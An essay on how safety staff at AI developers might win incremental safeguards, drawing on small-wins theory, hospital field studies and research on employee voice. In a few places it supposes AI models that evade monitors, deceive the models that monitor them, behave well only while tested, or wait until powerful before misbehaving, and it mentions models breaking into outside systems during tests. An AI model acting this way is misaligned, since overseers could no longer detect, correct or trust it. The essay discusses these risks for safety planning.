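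They prefer modest policies that are hard to reverse, gain supporters over time, and gradually cover more people to a single large reform. They argue that policies requiring everyone to change at once usually fail to win enough support, and that the few that pass tend to cause a shock that derails the policy. Making a policy hard to reverse is similar to a reformed smoker paying a friend on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday.

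Levin and colleagues focus on whether a first step lasts and grows, rather than on its size. Their argument depends on there being enough time for that growth. They cite a 2006 estimate that emissions had to peak within roughly ten years to avoid dangerous warming. Emissions had not peaked by 2016, though a larger policy that never passed would not have lowered them either.

Other sources report that small wins sometimes spread and sometimes stall. An interview in Resource (2026), the magazine of Wageningen University, describes how Ruud Zanders, a Dutch poultry farmer, decided to keep hens in better conditions and feed them only leftovers from other production. People in other countries have since adopted his idea. Bours, Wanzenböck and Frenken found in *Small wins for grand challenges* that local efforts reinforce each other but are generally too weak to transform existing practices, because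 policy gives them little support. In *A small wins framework to overcome the evaluation paradox of governing wicked problems*, Termeer and Dewulf (2019) concede that their approach will clash with what they call unrealistic expectations of rapid and radical solutions. But if a problem has a deadline, it is reasonable to want a rapid solution, even though it may be impossible to get one.

### Counting wins that last

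A simple model drops Weick's assumption that wins are permanent. Suppose that safety staff win *w* safeguards a year, and that the safeguards already in place disappear at a rate of *r* a year. Managers might cancel a safeguard, or the next model might be capable enough to get round it. If the staff start with none, the average number in place after *T* years is:

(w/r)(1 − e^(−rT))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The number rises quickly at first and then levels off at w/r, where losses cancel out gains. The table uses invented figures and assumes four wins a year.

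| Years | No losses | r = 0.2 (average life five years) | r = 0.5 (average life two years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 40 | 17.3 | 7.9 |

When *r* is 0.2, the average number of safeguards reaches ten after about three and a half years, but when *r* is 0.5 it never passes eight.

How much this matters depends on how the safeguards work. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 10% and each safeguard removes 5% of the remaining risk. Every win then helps, even if time runs out early. With *r* at 0.2, the staff would bring the risk down to about 7.1% after two years and 4.1% after ten.

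Now suppose that the safeguards work only if all ten are in place, as when a thief could steal a model through any one of ten unguarded entrances. After two years the staff would have six or seven safeguards on average, and the risk would still be 10%. If wins and losses happen independently and at random, the staff have about a 13% chance of getting ten wins by then. Even that estimate is high, because it counts any ten wins, and the opportunities that come up may not include all ten safeguards the problem requires.

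Suppose the staff could instead spend the two years campaigning for a single reform that would bring in ten safeguards at once if it succeeded and none if it failed. The campaign is the better choice only if its chance of success is above about 70% when each safeguard helps separately, or above 13% when the safeguards work only as a set of ten. So two people who agree about office politics could still disagree about whether to pursue small wins, because they disagree about how the safeguards work.

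Making safeguards last also matters less when the deadline is near. With *r* at 0.2, doubling the pace to eight wins a year would give the staff 13.2 safeguards after two years, while halving the rate of loss would give them 7.3. After ten years, the figures would be 34.6 and 25.3. The advice from Levin and colleagues to make policies hard to reverse is therefore more useful to people who have a decade than to people who have two years.

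Trying several things at once can increase the pace. Morone and Woodhouse describe how the Manhattan Project pursued several methods of enriching uranium simultaneously because its leaders thought they could not wait for one to fail before trying another. A safety team could do the same with methods of monitoring a model, but it would have to ask executives for enough staff and computing power.

AI developers face risks of both kinds. A filter that blocks half of all requests for help with weapons is useful even on its own. But if a capable model tries to evade its monitors, one gap may be enough, and safeguards elsewhere won't close it.

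### Whether AI safety allows a second attempt

Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argued that if this process works for AI, humanity probably survives anyway. He concluded that most of the danger lies in cases where the process fails, and that people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those. On this view, a safety researcher who keeps improving what her company can already see and fix may be working mainly on the problems least likely to kill people.

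*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) replies that people's actions now can affect which of these situations they end up in. It also argues that people probably can't solve the problem by reasoning alone, because errors accumulate in long arguments that nobody checks against experience.

Some invented numbers show how both could be right. Suppose there is a 50% chance that engineers will be able to fix mistakes as they appear. If they can, the risk of catastrophe is 2%, and if they can't, it is 20%. The overall risk is 11%, and 10 of those 11 percentage points come from the second case, as Wentworth's argument implies. Halving the risk in the first case would reduce the total by only half a point, but raising the chance that engineers can fix mistakes from 50% to 60% would reduce it by 1.8 points.

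By this reasoning, the most valuable small wins are those that make later mistakes easier to notice or reverse. Examples include a rule against deleting records of a model's actions and a delay between training a model and letting staff use it widely. Making a model refuse requests more politely would matter much less, even if customers noticed it more.

People can learn before a decisive moment even if they will have only one chance at it. Morone and Woodhouse point out that pilots and air traffic controllers prepare for emergencies by making mistakes in simulators. Safety staff can similarly test how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to sabotage their work. The comparison is limited because an advanced model, unlike a simulated storm, may detect the test and behave well until it is over.

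The disagreement among AI researchers is partly about how much careful practice can achieve. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers whether developers could start with a model that mostly accepts correction and improve it step by step until it always does. Its author takes the possibility seriously but thinks trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

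### Layers and near misses

Morone and Woodhouse propose changing the conditions so that people can make mistakes without serious harm. Their best example is research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the mid-1970s, scientists feared that it might cause new epidemics. The US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest. Researchers then tested worst-case scenarios under controlled conditions. As reassuring results came in, the agency relaxed the rules step by step, eventually dropping all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements.

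The small steps came after one large precaution, taken by an agency that could forbid experiments. Safety staff at an AI company usually have no such power. They can propose strict limits before a new kind of model goes into use, but they need executives or legislators to impose them. Once such limits are in place, loosening them in small steps is fairly safe. But if staff can only add small restrictions over time, each one may come a model too late.

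Nuclear engineers assumed that operators and designers would make errors, so they built reactors with layers of protection, including wide safety margins, backup systems and emergency cooling. At first they also relied on a containment building to hold whatever escaped. If three layers each stop 90% of failures and work independently, only one failure in a thousand gets through. But if a single cause disables all three layers in 1% of cases, about 11 in a thousand get through. At an AI developer, such a cause might be a model that learns to deceive the models that monitor it.

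Layers of protection can also become inadequate as a technology grows. After 1966, regulators no longer considered containment guaranteed to hold in the larger reactors, and put more emphasis on preventing accidents from becoming severe. Safety staff may face the same problem with each new model. A safeguard they won last year can still be in place and appear in the company's reports after it has stopped being enough.

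When layers of protection hold, people can learn from failures that would otherwise have been disasters. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, revealed poor management and errors in maintenance, operation and design. Yet the average radiation dose to residents within fifty miles was less than 1% of their annual dose from natural sources. Regulators then changed operator training, control panels and emergency procedures. The 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems during tests gave safety staff a similar chance to learn.

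This is probably the best answer to the objection that nobody can learn from disasters that have not happened. It works for failures that first appear in smaller, visible forms. A model that waits until it is powerful before it misbehaves would produce few near misses, so a year without any would be weak evidence of safety. Morone and Woodhouse also found that learning from experience was the least developed of the strategies they studied, because regulators mostly waited for errors instead of arranging in advance to notice them.

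Their evidence comes from a country that, by their account, had avoided catastrophe. They attribute this partly to sensible regulation and partly to luck, and they add that some harms may not have emerged yet. In India, by contrast, a leak from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal killed several thousand people in 1984. The cases they studied make it plausible that layered precautions and careful testing help, but don't show how often the same precautions would have failed.

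### False assurance

A small win can make people feel safer than they are. In the 1970s, some regulators and advocates of nuclear power wanted to use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chances of different accidents, to show how safe reactors were overall. Other experts objected that the method was good at finding weak points in a design but could not reliably estimate the absolute risk. Similarly, an AI evaluator may persuade her company to add a test for dangerous capabilities so that it can find problems, and an executive may later cite the test as proof that there are none.

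Weick thought that small wins succeed politically because they leave basic values unchallenged, so the losing side can accept them easily. For the same reason, they can pose no threat to a company that doesn't want to change. Levin and colleagues describe governments that postpone action on climate by announcing commitments with little or no immediate effect. Weick counts only implemented changes as small wins, so such an announcement doesn't qualify, but people outside the organisation may be unable to tell the difference.

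It is less clear that small wins use up the will for larger change. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing fluorocarbons, which scientists thought were damaging the ozone layer, because this step was cheap and available. Few countries followed, manufacturers kept using the chemicals in refrigerators and solvents, and by the late 1980s worldwide releases of ozone-depleting chemicals were as high as they had been at the peak of the controversy. Morone and Woodhouse thought the necessary international cooperation improbable, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and then tightened it until it covered nearly all such chemicals.

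The aerosol ban did not prevent the larger agreement, though it may have contributed little to it. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, so governments had visible evidence of damage while there was still time to repair it, a warning that people working on AI cannot count on.

Small wins can also make people willing to go further. Weick describes how the community organiser Saul Alinsky persuaded a demoralised neighbourhood group to picket for the return of infant medical care, which he knew the authorities would grant if anyone asked. The easy victory energised the group. Neither this story nor the ozone case establishes which effect is more common. A safety researcher can reduce the risk of false assurance by writing down what each new safeguard does not cover and what finding would make her stop relying on it.

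### Groundwork for a crisis

The slow start of a small-wins strategy matters less if its main purpose is to prepare for a moment when large changes become possible. Meyerson's variable-term opportunism includes this kind of waiting. Ruckelshaus could sue five cities on his agency's first day because an 80-year-old law was still in force and his staff had prepared. For most of those 80 years, someone judging the law by its results would probably have considered it a failure.

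Safety staff could do similar groundwork by drafting a rule for halting a training run, finding out who has the authority to use it, and keeping the evidence that would justify it. None of this lowers the risk much by itself, but after a serious incident it could help staff quickly secure the ten safeguards that a patient campaign would have taken years to win, if the incident leaves people time to respond.

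A crisis can also produce the wrong reforms. American nuclear regulators moved from issue to issue in reaction to events, and sometimes became preoccupied with less important ones. Morone and Woodhouse report that regulators imposed so many design changes that the important ones became confused with the rest. Someone who has chosen a few priorities before an accident can use them to argue against the many less important changes that others will propose afterwards.

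She would also benefit from having executives rehearse her plan, not just read it. An accident alarms everyone, and according to Weick, alarmed people learn new procedures badly but carry out practised ones quite well.

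## Field studies: insiders who changed their organisations

Staff may never use a safety plan, even one that executives have approved and rehearsed. American hospitals had this problem after July 2003, when a regulation limited surgical residents, who are doctors in training, to 80 hours a week. Residents had traditionally worked 100 to 120. Over the following year, first-year residents kept within the limit in only a third of general surgery programmes.

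In *Operating Room*, Kellogg (2009) compared two teaching hospitals, which she calls Advent and Bayshore, as they prepared for the rule. Reformers won at Advent and lost at Bayshore, so she could look for what distinguished the successful reformers. Meyerson's cases don't allow this comparison because most of them are successes.

### Two hospitals

Kellogg observed both hospitals for 15 months, starting in April 2002. That July, each set up a team of residents to cover the nights so that the others could go home earlier. First-year residents, or interns, had been arriving at four in the morning and leaving at about nine at night, because they did all the routine paperwork and checks themselves. To get down to 80 hours a week, they had to hand over any unfinished work at six in the evening. But the residents on the night team were senior to them, and by surgical custom a junior never asked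 a senior to do routine work.

The directors of surgery at both hospitals backed the change because a programme that broke the rule could lose its accreditation. Kellogg also counted similar numbers of reformers among the more senior residents, with 12 at Advent and 11 at Bayshore.

Many staff surgeons and senior residents opposed interns handing over work. They gossiped about interns who did, and several surgeons told Kellogg that they spent less time teaching those interns. Interns who stayed late got more interesting operations. At both hospitals the interns soon stopped trying to hand over work.

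Reformers then began to talk among themselves at lunch tables and in the residents' on-call rooms. Sociologists call such places free spaces, and have used them to explain why movements that met in Black churches or women's groups succeeded. They had not checked whether failed movements also had free spaces. Both hospitals had these spaces, and in both the reformers gained enough confidence to ask the directors to restate the rule. About five months after the night teams started, interns began handing over work again. Opponents on the night team "forgot" to do the work, patients missed tests they needed before surgery, and senior residents blamed the interns.

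The two hospitals differed in how their surgical teams held an afternoon meeting. At Advent, each team met in a private room or a quiet part of a ward, and usually everyone came: the chief resident, the senior, the intern and the doctor about to take over for the night. Bayshore's teams met in a lounge where other residents were using the computers, and often only one of the senior people came. When everyone on an Advent team happened to favour the change, they could work out together how to do it. Kellogg uses the term "relational spaces" for meetings like Advent's, which keep opponents out, leave time to talk about more than the day's tasks, and include someone from every job that has to change.

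One night doctor at Advent offered to write the patients' notes overnight, but warned that he wouldn't manage it on busy nights. The chief said the intern could then write them later in the day. A night doctor at Bayshore made the same offer, and when she once failed to finish, the intern blamed himself. Kellogg took detailed notes on 31 of the Advent meetings. The team identified a practical problem together in 61% of them and negotiated a solution in 55%. She recorded no such joint problem-solving in 149 conversations at lunch tables and in call rooms.

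Because Advent's reformers kept handing over work, the failures continued and the surgeons grew angrier. The reformers could reply that handovers went smoothly on their own teams. Ten and a half months after the night teams started, the surgeons agreed to put an intern on the night team in place of a rotating group of seniors. Bayshore's reformers had proposed the same change, but they had stopped attempting handovers, so the surgeons had no reason to agree. By the end, interns handed over routine work in 91% of the 35 shift changes that Kellogg tracked at Advent and in none of the 30 at Bayshore.

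Kellogg's explanation is stronger because Advent assigned residents to teams at random before the year began, so the reformers there didn't choose their teammates. They had a team to themselves in only 15 of the year's 48 monthly rosters and did not attempt the change on mixed teams, which counts against the idea that Advent simply had a more open culture. However, Kellogg worked out her explanation after she knew the outcome. She had also cut her time at Bayshore from at least 20 hours a week to about five once practice there looked settled, so she had more chances to notice useful meetings at Advent. She concludes that change required the shared confidence and new roles that Advent's teams built, but a comparison of two hospitals can't establish that.

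The new practice could easily have lapsed, because new interns arrive every year. Kellogg's fieldwork ended just before the regulation took effect, so it could not show whether the practice lasted after that. Anyone on the ward could see whether it was working, but outsiders could not, because the directors chose not to collect time sheets that the accrediting body might demand to see. An AI developer could have the same reason to put off measuring how well it follows a new safety rule.

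### Who an insider knows

Two hospitals are too few to show whether some insiders are generally better placed than others. Battilana and Casciaro (2012), in *Change Agents, Networks, and Institutions*, followed 68 projects in Britain's National Health Service, each started by a manager with a clinical background as part of a two-week business school course. The researchers asked these managers whom they dealt with and how well those people knew one another. Twelve months after the projects began, the researchers asked the managers how far each change had become standard practice, and checked each manager's answers with two colleagues.

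They also scored how far each project broke with the established order, in which doctors outrank other professions and hospitals outrank other health organisations. For example, letting nurses decide when a patient could go home challenged that order, whereas a computerised booking system did not.

To describe a manager's contacts, they used a measure that the sociologist Ronald Burt calls constraint:

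Σⱼ (pⱼ + Σ_q p_q · p_qj)²

Here pⱼ is the share of her time and effort that the manager gives to contact j, p_q is the share she gives to another contact, q, and p_qj is the share that q gives to j. If she divides her time equally among four people who don't know one another, her score is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If all four also know one another equally well, it is about 0.77. The score is low when she connects people who would otherwise have little contact and high when she belongs to a close-knit group.

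Managers whose contacts were less connected to each other did better with changes that upset the established order, while those whose contacts were more connected did better with changes that didn't, so neither kind of network was better overall. One nurse who wanted nurses to discharge patients told hospital managers that it would shorten waiting times, nurses that it would give them a stronger voice, and doctors that it would reduce their workload. A nurse who tried the same reform elsewhere got on well with her fellow nurses but hardly knew the doctors, one of whom told the chief executive that he would not do it. The booking system did not upset the established order, and connected contacts helped there. Martin, whose contacts all trusted one another, succeeded in a few months, while Robert, whose contacts were strangers to each other, struggled for more than six.

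Kellogg's hospital study may not contradict this, even though a close-knit group there won a change that upset the hierarchy. The meetings at Advent brought allies together and kept opponents out. Battilana and Casciaro measured whether a manager's contacts in general knew one another, and opponents who know one another can organise. An insider might therefore want a close-knit group of allies and other contacts who don't know one another, though neither study tested that combination.

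Change agents were more likely to succeed if the colleagues who came to them for advice outnumbered those they went to, but seniority did not improve their chances. *The Network Secrets of Great Change Agents* (2013), which Battilana and Casciaro wrote for managers, describes John, a senior doctor who had been at his hospital for less than a year. He was about to give up on a nurse-led clinic when Carol, a nurse with far less seniority, offered to help. Colleagues relied on her to explain the hospital's politics, and she won them over. Everyone who ran a project was at least a middle manager, so the finding doesn't mean that rank is irrelevant for a researcher with no managerial authority.

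### Friends, fence-sitters and opponents

The same article divides influential colleagues into supporters, opponents and fence-sitters, who see both good and bad in a proposal. Close friendships with supporters made no difference, because people who liked an idea helped anyway. Friendships with fence-sitters helped with every kind of change. Friendships with opponents helped with small changes but hindered large ones.

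Battilana and Casciaro (2013), in *Overcoming Resistance to Organizational Change*, describe a change agent's close tie to an undecided colleague as an emotional basis for co-opting that colleague. One doctor, who wanted a physiotherapist to take over a rehabilitation unit from a physician, concentrated on undecided colleagues. One of these colleagues later said that they knew the doctor well, liked her, and could not be among those who stopped her.

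Affection for colleagues can also work against a reformer. Another manager tried the same reform and failed. An old friend, Mary, was among those who kept opposing it, which the manager said "was a bit hard on me". A safety researcher whose closest friends at work are in charge of launching models may object less because she hates to spoil their week, even if she hasn't been promoted or changed her mind about the risk. Battilana and Casciaro advise reformers to hear opponents out and then keep them at a distance. This protects a reformer's resolve but makes her slower to notice if she is wrong.

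Sixty-eight projects is a small sample for a finding that depends on both the network and the kind of change. The managers had volunteered for a course on leading change and described their own networks, though interviews with colleagues supported their descriptions in the eight projects the researchers studied most closely. Success was fairly visible, because colleagues could see whether nurses were discharging patients. Hospital managers could have reversed most of these changes later, and nobody checked after the first year.

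The nurse's tactic of giving each group a different reason is also difficult to copy. Battilana and Casciaro think it works partly because people who don't know one another are unlikely to compare what they have heard. But at an AI developer, a lawyer, a product manager and an executive may all read the same risk assessment. A researcher can tell the lawyer about liability and the product manager about angry customers, provided both are true. If she gives them different estimates of the danger and they find out, she will lose the reputation for accuracy that made them listen to her.

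### How partner benefits spread

Lesbian and gay employees in the United States won health insurance for their partners at hundreds of companies, many of which competed with each other. In 1990 no major corporation provided it. By early 2004 more than 200 of the Fortune 500 did. Raeburn's *Working It Out* (2004), a study of the country's thousand largest companies, found that most of those that adopted the benefits did so only after groups of their own employees had pressed for them.

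Counts by the Human Rights Campaign, an advocacy group, show that Fortune 500 companies adopted benefits for same-sex couples at an uneven pace. The number offering them was 113 in 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More Firms Offer Benefits to Gay Couples*. The finance magazine CFO gives 246 for 2005 and 253 for June 2006. Associated Press' *Same sex benefits growing at Fortune 500 firms* (2013) put the share at over two-thirds, with Walmart about to offer the benefits for the first time. So about 11 companies a year adopted them in the 1990s and about 27 a year between 2000 and 2005, after which the pace fell back to roughly 11. It took 14 years to reach two-fifths of the list and 23 to reach two-thirds.

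*Effects of Movements and Opportunities*, a statistical study of when Fortune 500 companies adopted the benefits, found that companies with employee groups adopted them at a higher rate. The effect was weaker where a few local advocacy organisations held most of the movement's resources, perhaps because strong outside groups were doing some of the work that employees did elsewhere. The study is better evidence than a list of successful campaigns, but employee groups may have been more likely to form where managers were already sympathetic, in which case the groups would deserve less of the credit.

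Employees were one source of pressure among several. *Taking Sides* examined three others between 1990 and 2003: coercion, for example by law, imitation of other companies, and professional norms about how a decent employer behaves. Recruitment became another reason to offer the benefits. A consultant told the Los Angeles Times that job candidates increasingly asked about them, and that interviews went poorly at companies without them. Early on, an executive could worry that customers would object. Presumably that worry became less convincing as more companies adopted the benefits without harm, and eventually companies had to justify not offering them.

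A company could cancel the benefits, but every employee with an insured partner would know at once. Success was also very visible, because anyone could count the companies that offered the benefits and publish the total each year. Campaigners could use that total to press the companies that still didn't.

Some AI safety practices might spread in the same way. Safety frameworks have already spread from Anthropic to its rivals, and such documents are easy to count and copy. A company that insured its employees' partners gained an advantage in recruitment even if no rival followed, and the advantage was larger while rivals held back. By contrast, a developer that delays a model alone loses customers to companies that don't, and the delay does little for safety if a rival releases something equally dangerous. Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause suggests that rivals can also lead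 a company to weaken its safety commitments.

Employees at several companies can press for the same change at once, as some AI staff did in a joint statement in July 2026. That could ease each employer's fear of going first, if it believed the others would follow.

### Making a promise easy to keep

An employer may adopt a policy and do nothing to carry it out. In the mid-2000s, companies in France announced diversity policies covering "gender, disability, age…", which included gay and lesbian employees only in the ellipsis. *Escaping the Ellipsis of Diversity* (Buchter, 2020) describes how activists responded. They produced free materials and model programmes that companies could use straight away, which made the promise of inclusion easy to keep. They then used the same materials to expose employers who had made that promise and done little.

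An employer can say that it supports a policy but hasn't had time to work out the details, until somebody does that work and hands it over. Safety staff could do this for a commitment to monitor models inside the company by writing the monitoring code, a form for reporting incidents and a short guide for the engineers on duty. If managers still didn't switch the monitoring on, lack of time would plainly not be the reason.

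In *Using Longitudinal Web Archives to Study Insider Activists' Non-market Strategies*, Buchter (2023) describes tracing more than 15 years of regular posts by activist groups at five French organisations on the groups' own websites. The posts let her follow small daily efforts that few people would remember later. Activists worked this way partly because they could lose their positions if they were too disruptive. They wrote the posts at the time, which makes the material less open to hindsight than Meyerson's interviews, but they also chose what to post. All five organisations had an active group, so the posts can't show what would have happened without one.

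Progress was gradual, and an employer could drop a training programme at any time, but the activists would still have the materials and could offer them again to the next manager. Buchter's *Companies Can Do Better than the Law* (2019) reports that French insiders also moved company rules beyond symbolic compliance on parental leave for same-sex couples, a quota for disabled employees and accommodations for Muslims. Such rules are easier to check than a general promise of inclusion.

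French activists also had help from outside. Buchter and Lobbedez (2025), in *How Activists Collaboratively Divide the Labor of Making Change*, studied eight groups that campaigned for LGBT rights at work, some inside employers and some outside. The groups backed up one another's actions, pressed employers to respond, threatened reputations and shared data. Sometimes insiders threatened a company's reputation while outsiders offered it advice. This deliberate cooperation differs from a radical flank effect, in which a movement's more radical part changes support for its moderate part whether or not anyone planned it.

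Some of the insider groups were registered non-profit associations within their employers. According to *Insiders and outsiders* (2026), NEOMA business school's summary of the study, this gave them legal standing and formal channels that individual employees lack. The groups mostly achieved intermediate results, such as new lines of communication and official replies to complaints. These are worth having, but an AI developer could provide all of them and still release a model on the original date.

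### What a safety team can assemble

Building alliances, one of Meyerson's four tactics, takes less authority than most ways of changing a company. An evaluator who wants more time for tests can start with a private meeting, but she needs a safeguards engineer, someone who runs the computers, and a product manager who can say how an extra week would affect the launch. If only safety staff come, they will probably agree with each other and change little, like the reformers at the lunch tables. The meeting should be hidden from anyone who might punish those who attend, and company chat is a poor place for it because employers can usually read the messages.

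She also needs proof that the change works. When surgeons said that handovers were dangerous, Advent's reformers could point to their own teams. A safety team could persuade the people responsible for one model to try the longer tests, and record the results and how much time the tests actually took. That record would be more likely to convince an undecided manager than another memo, and producing it requires only one willing group.

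When a company splits up a safety team, as OpenAI did with Preparedness, the specialists can get to know colleagues who don't know one another. That kind of network helped NHS managers with larger changes. But the specialists may lose the regular meeting where they could plan together, and would have to set one up themselves.

The directors' support is harder to replace. At Advent, the people at the top wanted the change, a regulator backed them, and the people below them resisted. That resembles a safety team trying to get engineers to follow a monitoring rule that executives have already approved. When the team wants to postpone a launch, the executives are likely to be the ones resisting, and even a good meeting of middle-ranking allies has much less support to draw on. Kellogg's study is therefore better evidence that alliances can help carry out safety rules than that they can win costly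 new ones.

Advent's surgeons also gave in because repeated failures were disrupting their work. Safety staff can let an unfinished evaluation inconvenience executives, for instance by declining to sign off until it is done, but they can't responsibly let a dangerous failure happen to prove a point, especially an irreversible one.

Advent's reformers needed most of a year to change one evening routine. A researcher at an AI developer who starts looking for allies when a worrying result arrives will probably be too late to affect that model. She can get to know the undecided managers before she needs anything from them.

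## Surveys and experiments: what happens when employees speak up

MacMillan et al. (2020) studied when employees warn their managers about risks and when managers accept those warnings. The researchers expected both to happen more often in close working relationships, but neither did, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows*. Friendships did help the NHS managers in Battilana and Casciaro's study, but those managers were trying to win colleagues over to a new practice.

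Researchers call warnings prohibitive voice and suggestions for improvement promotive voice. An evaluator who says that a model is not ready is using prohibitive voice, and an engineer who proposes a faster way to run safety tests is using promotive voice. Many studies measure the two together, so their results are harder to apply to safety staff, whose most important news for executives is often bad.

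### Selling an issue

Employees engage in issue selling when they try to get senior managers to attend to an issue. In 2001 Jane Dutton, a management scholar, and three colleagues published an analysis of 82 accounts of issue selling at one nonprofit hospital. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*, they had asked 42 mid-level managers to describe successful and failed attempts. The issues included outdated practices, budgets and patient safety.

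The managers emphasised three kinds of move. Packaging is how a manager presents an issue and which other concerns she connects it to. Involvement is whom she brings in and when. Timing includes waiting for a good moment and persisting after a bad one. All three depended on knowing the hospital well, including who would be affected and what top management was trying to achieve.

An evaluator could use all three. She might present longer tests as a way to avoid an embarrassing failure, ask the engineers who would run them to help write the proposal, and raise it before anyone has announced a launch date. But if she wins longer tests by arguing that they prevent embarrassment, a manager can reasonably skip them for a model that only staff will use, even if that is the model she worries about most.

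Dutton's study has an advantage over Meyerson's cases because it includes failures as well as successes, but all the accounts came from one organisation and from memory. A manager who knows that her proposal failed may blame her timing even if it made no difference. The study is therefore good evidence of what experienced managers believe about persuading their superiors, but weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct.

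Managers also judge whether to raise an issue at all. In two studies published in 1997, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues asked middle managers what made a situation favourable for doing so. The managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture. If people mostly raise issues when they expect to be heard, accounts of issue selling will tend to leave out the least welcome issues.

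### Why employees keep quiet

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) looked at the issues people did not raise. They interviewed 40 full-time employees taking part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. Thirty-four said they had at least once felt unable to tell a superior about a concern they thought was important. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up.

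Fifteen people said they could not discuss a colleague's or boss's poor performance, which was the most common topic. Fourteen mentioned problems with how the organisation worked, nine mentioned disagreement with company policies or decisions, and eight mentioned ethics or fairness. A safety objection can involve all of these at once. For example, telling executives that a model is not ready may imply that somebody did the work badly.

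The interviewees gave several reasons for their silence, and many gave more than one. It matters which of these fears anonymity would relieve, because Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its scaling policy anonymously.

| Fear or belief | People, out of 40 | Would an anonymous report help? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a label such as "troublemaker" | 12 | Yes, if nobody guesses who wrote it |
| Damaging a relationship | 11 | Yes, on the same condition |
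| Speaking up would change nothing | 10 | No |
| Retaliation, such as losing a promotion | 9 | Yes, on the same condition |
| Hurting or embarrassing someone else | 8 | Not much |

The condition is hard to meet in a small team. If only four people understand a test well enough to criticise it, their manager can probably work out which of them criticised it.

More people feared a bad reputation than feared punishment. One woman at a consulting firm worried less about promotion than about whether she would "become an outcast in the family." Milliken and colleagues suggest that once coworkers think of someone as a troublemaker, they trust her less and leave her out of discussions. She then finds it harder to get their cooperation, her work suffers, and her poor work seems to prove them right. The researchers describe this part of their account as speculative. If it is correct, an employee can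 lose her influence without anyone deciding to punish her, and rules against retaliation would not protect her.

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 thought their colleagues were also uncomfortable raising the same issue. (The paper gives this as 74%, but 26 of 34 is 76%.) Some had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others.

Shared silence makes it dangerous for an executive to assume that someone would have reported a serious problem. Suppose that five evaluators know about a flaw and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one will speak. If they follow one another, so that either all of them speak or none do, the chance is still 30%. Adding more evaluators would therefore help only if they decided independently.

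We can't tell how common silence is from forty volunteers from one university's management classes. They were also fairly young, and nearly a third of them blamed their silence on inexperience or low rank, so the sample may overstate how common silence is. The researchers think it may instead understate it, because MBA students like to see themselves as people who speak up.

*When is silence golden* (2022), a meta-analysis of 168 samples with 63,134 employees, linked silence to leaders' behavior, employees' dispositions and how employees see their jobs. It also found that the best predictors of silence differ from the best predictors of speaking up. An employee can therefore speak often and still be silent about what matters most. A safety researcher might make ten suggestions a month about testing software and never mention her doubts about the launch, and a manager who counted her suggestions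 would think she was speaking freely.

Keeping quiet may also be unpleasant. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (2025), another meta-analysis, found that burnout was more closely tied to silence than to voice. This could mean that silence wears people out, or that exhausted people stop bothering to object.

### Whether the door is open

In *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) used surveys from a restaurant chain to test how much a manager's behaviour affects whether employees speak up. In the first study, 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts described their general manager and reported how much they themselves spoke up. The second study followed 223 shift managers over ten months.

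The researchers compared openness, meaning that a manager shows he wants to hear ideas, with transformational leadership, which means inspiring people with a vision. In the first study, both were associated with employees speaking up more. In the second, once the researchers controlled for how much the shift managers had spoken up earlier, only openness still predicted speaking up. Openness seemed to work by increasing psychological safety, an employee's belief that speaking up will not harm her. Leaders who inspire people with a mission may therefore hear no more objections than leaders who don't, which matters at companies whose founders talk about saving the world.

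The effects were modest. According to Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, a summary of the paper, the leadership measures explained an additional 6% of the variation in voice in the first study and 2% in the second. The 2% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. At that correlation, if managers were split into a more open half and a less open half, about 55% of staff under the more open managers would speak up more than the typical employee, compared with about 45% under the less open ones.

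Detert and Burris suspected that their figures were near the low end, and that openness might matter more where people find it harder to change jobs. A waiter who dislikes his manager can take the same skills to another restaurant, so he has less to fear than someone who depends on one employer. Safety researchers only partly fit this pattern, because rival companies want to hire them but they would lose access to an unreleased model if they left. The link between openness and speaking up was also stronger among shift managers whose bosses rated them highly, so an open manager may hear mostly from the people he already rates highly.

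Surveys like these leave cause and effect uncertain. The first study relied only on employees' own descriptions, and a cheerful employee might rate both her boss and her own frankness highly. Managers may also become more open when their staff bring them good ideas. Elizabeth Morrison and two colleagues tested a related idea in a laboratory experiment and two surveys. They found that people who feel powerless withhold more of what they know, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was smaller when people saw their supervisor as open to input.

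In interviews for *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, people explaining why speaking up seemed risky or futile mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their own bosses. A safety researcher's team leader probably shares many of her worries and will welcome hearing about them, but the researcher can't tell from this how the executives further up, who set the launch date, will react.

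### How managers rate people who object

Ethan Burris then studied what managers think of employees who do speak up. He distinguished between challenging voice, which tries to change accepted policies or practices, and supportive voice, which defends them. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, his first study sampled 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors. He followed it with two experiments because a survey alone couldn't rule out that the challengers were simply worse at their jobs.

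Burris reported in 2012 that managers saw employees who spoke up in more challenging ways as worse performers and endorsed their ideas less. Managers' impressions of how loyal and how threatening the employee was helped explain both results. This is fairly direct evidence for the problem facing the tempered radical, who needs managers to see her as loyal while she asks them to change course.

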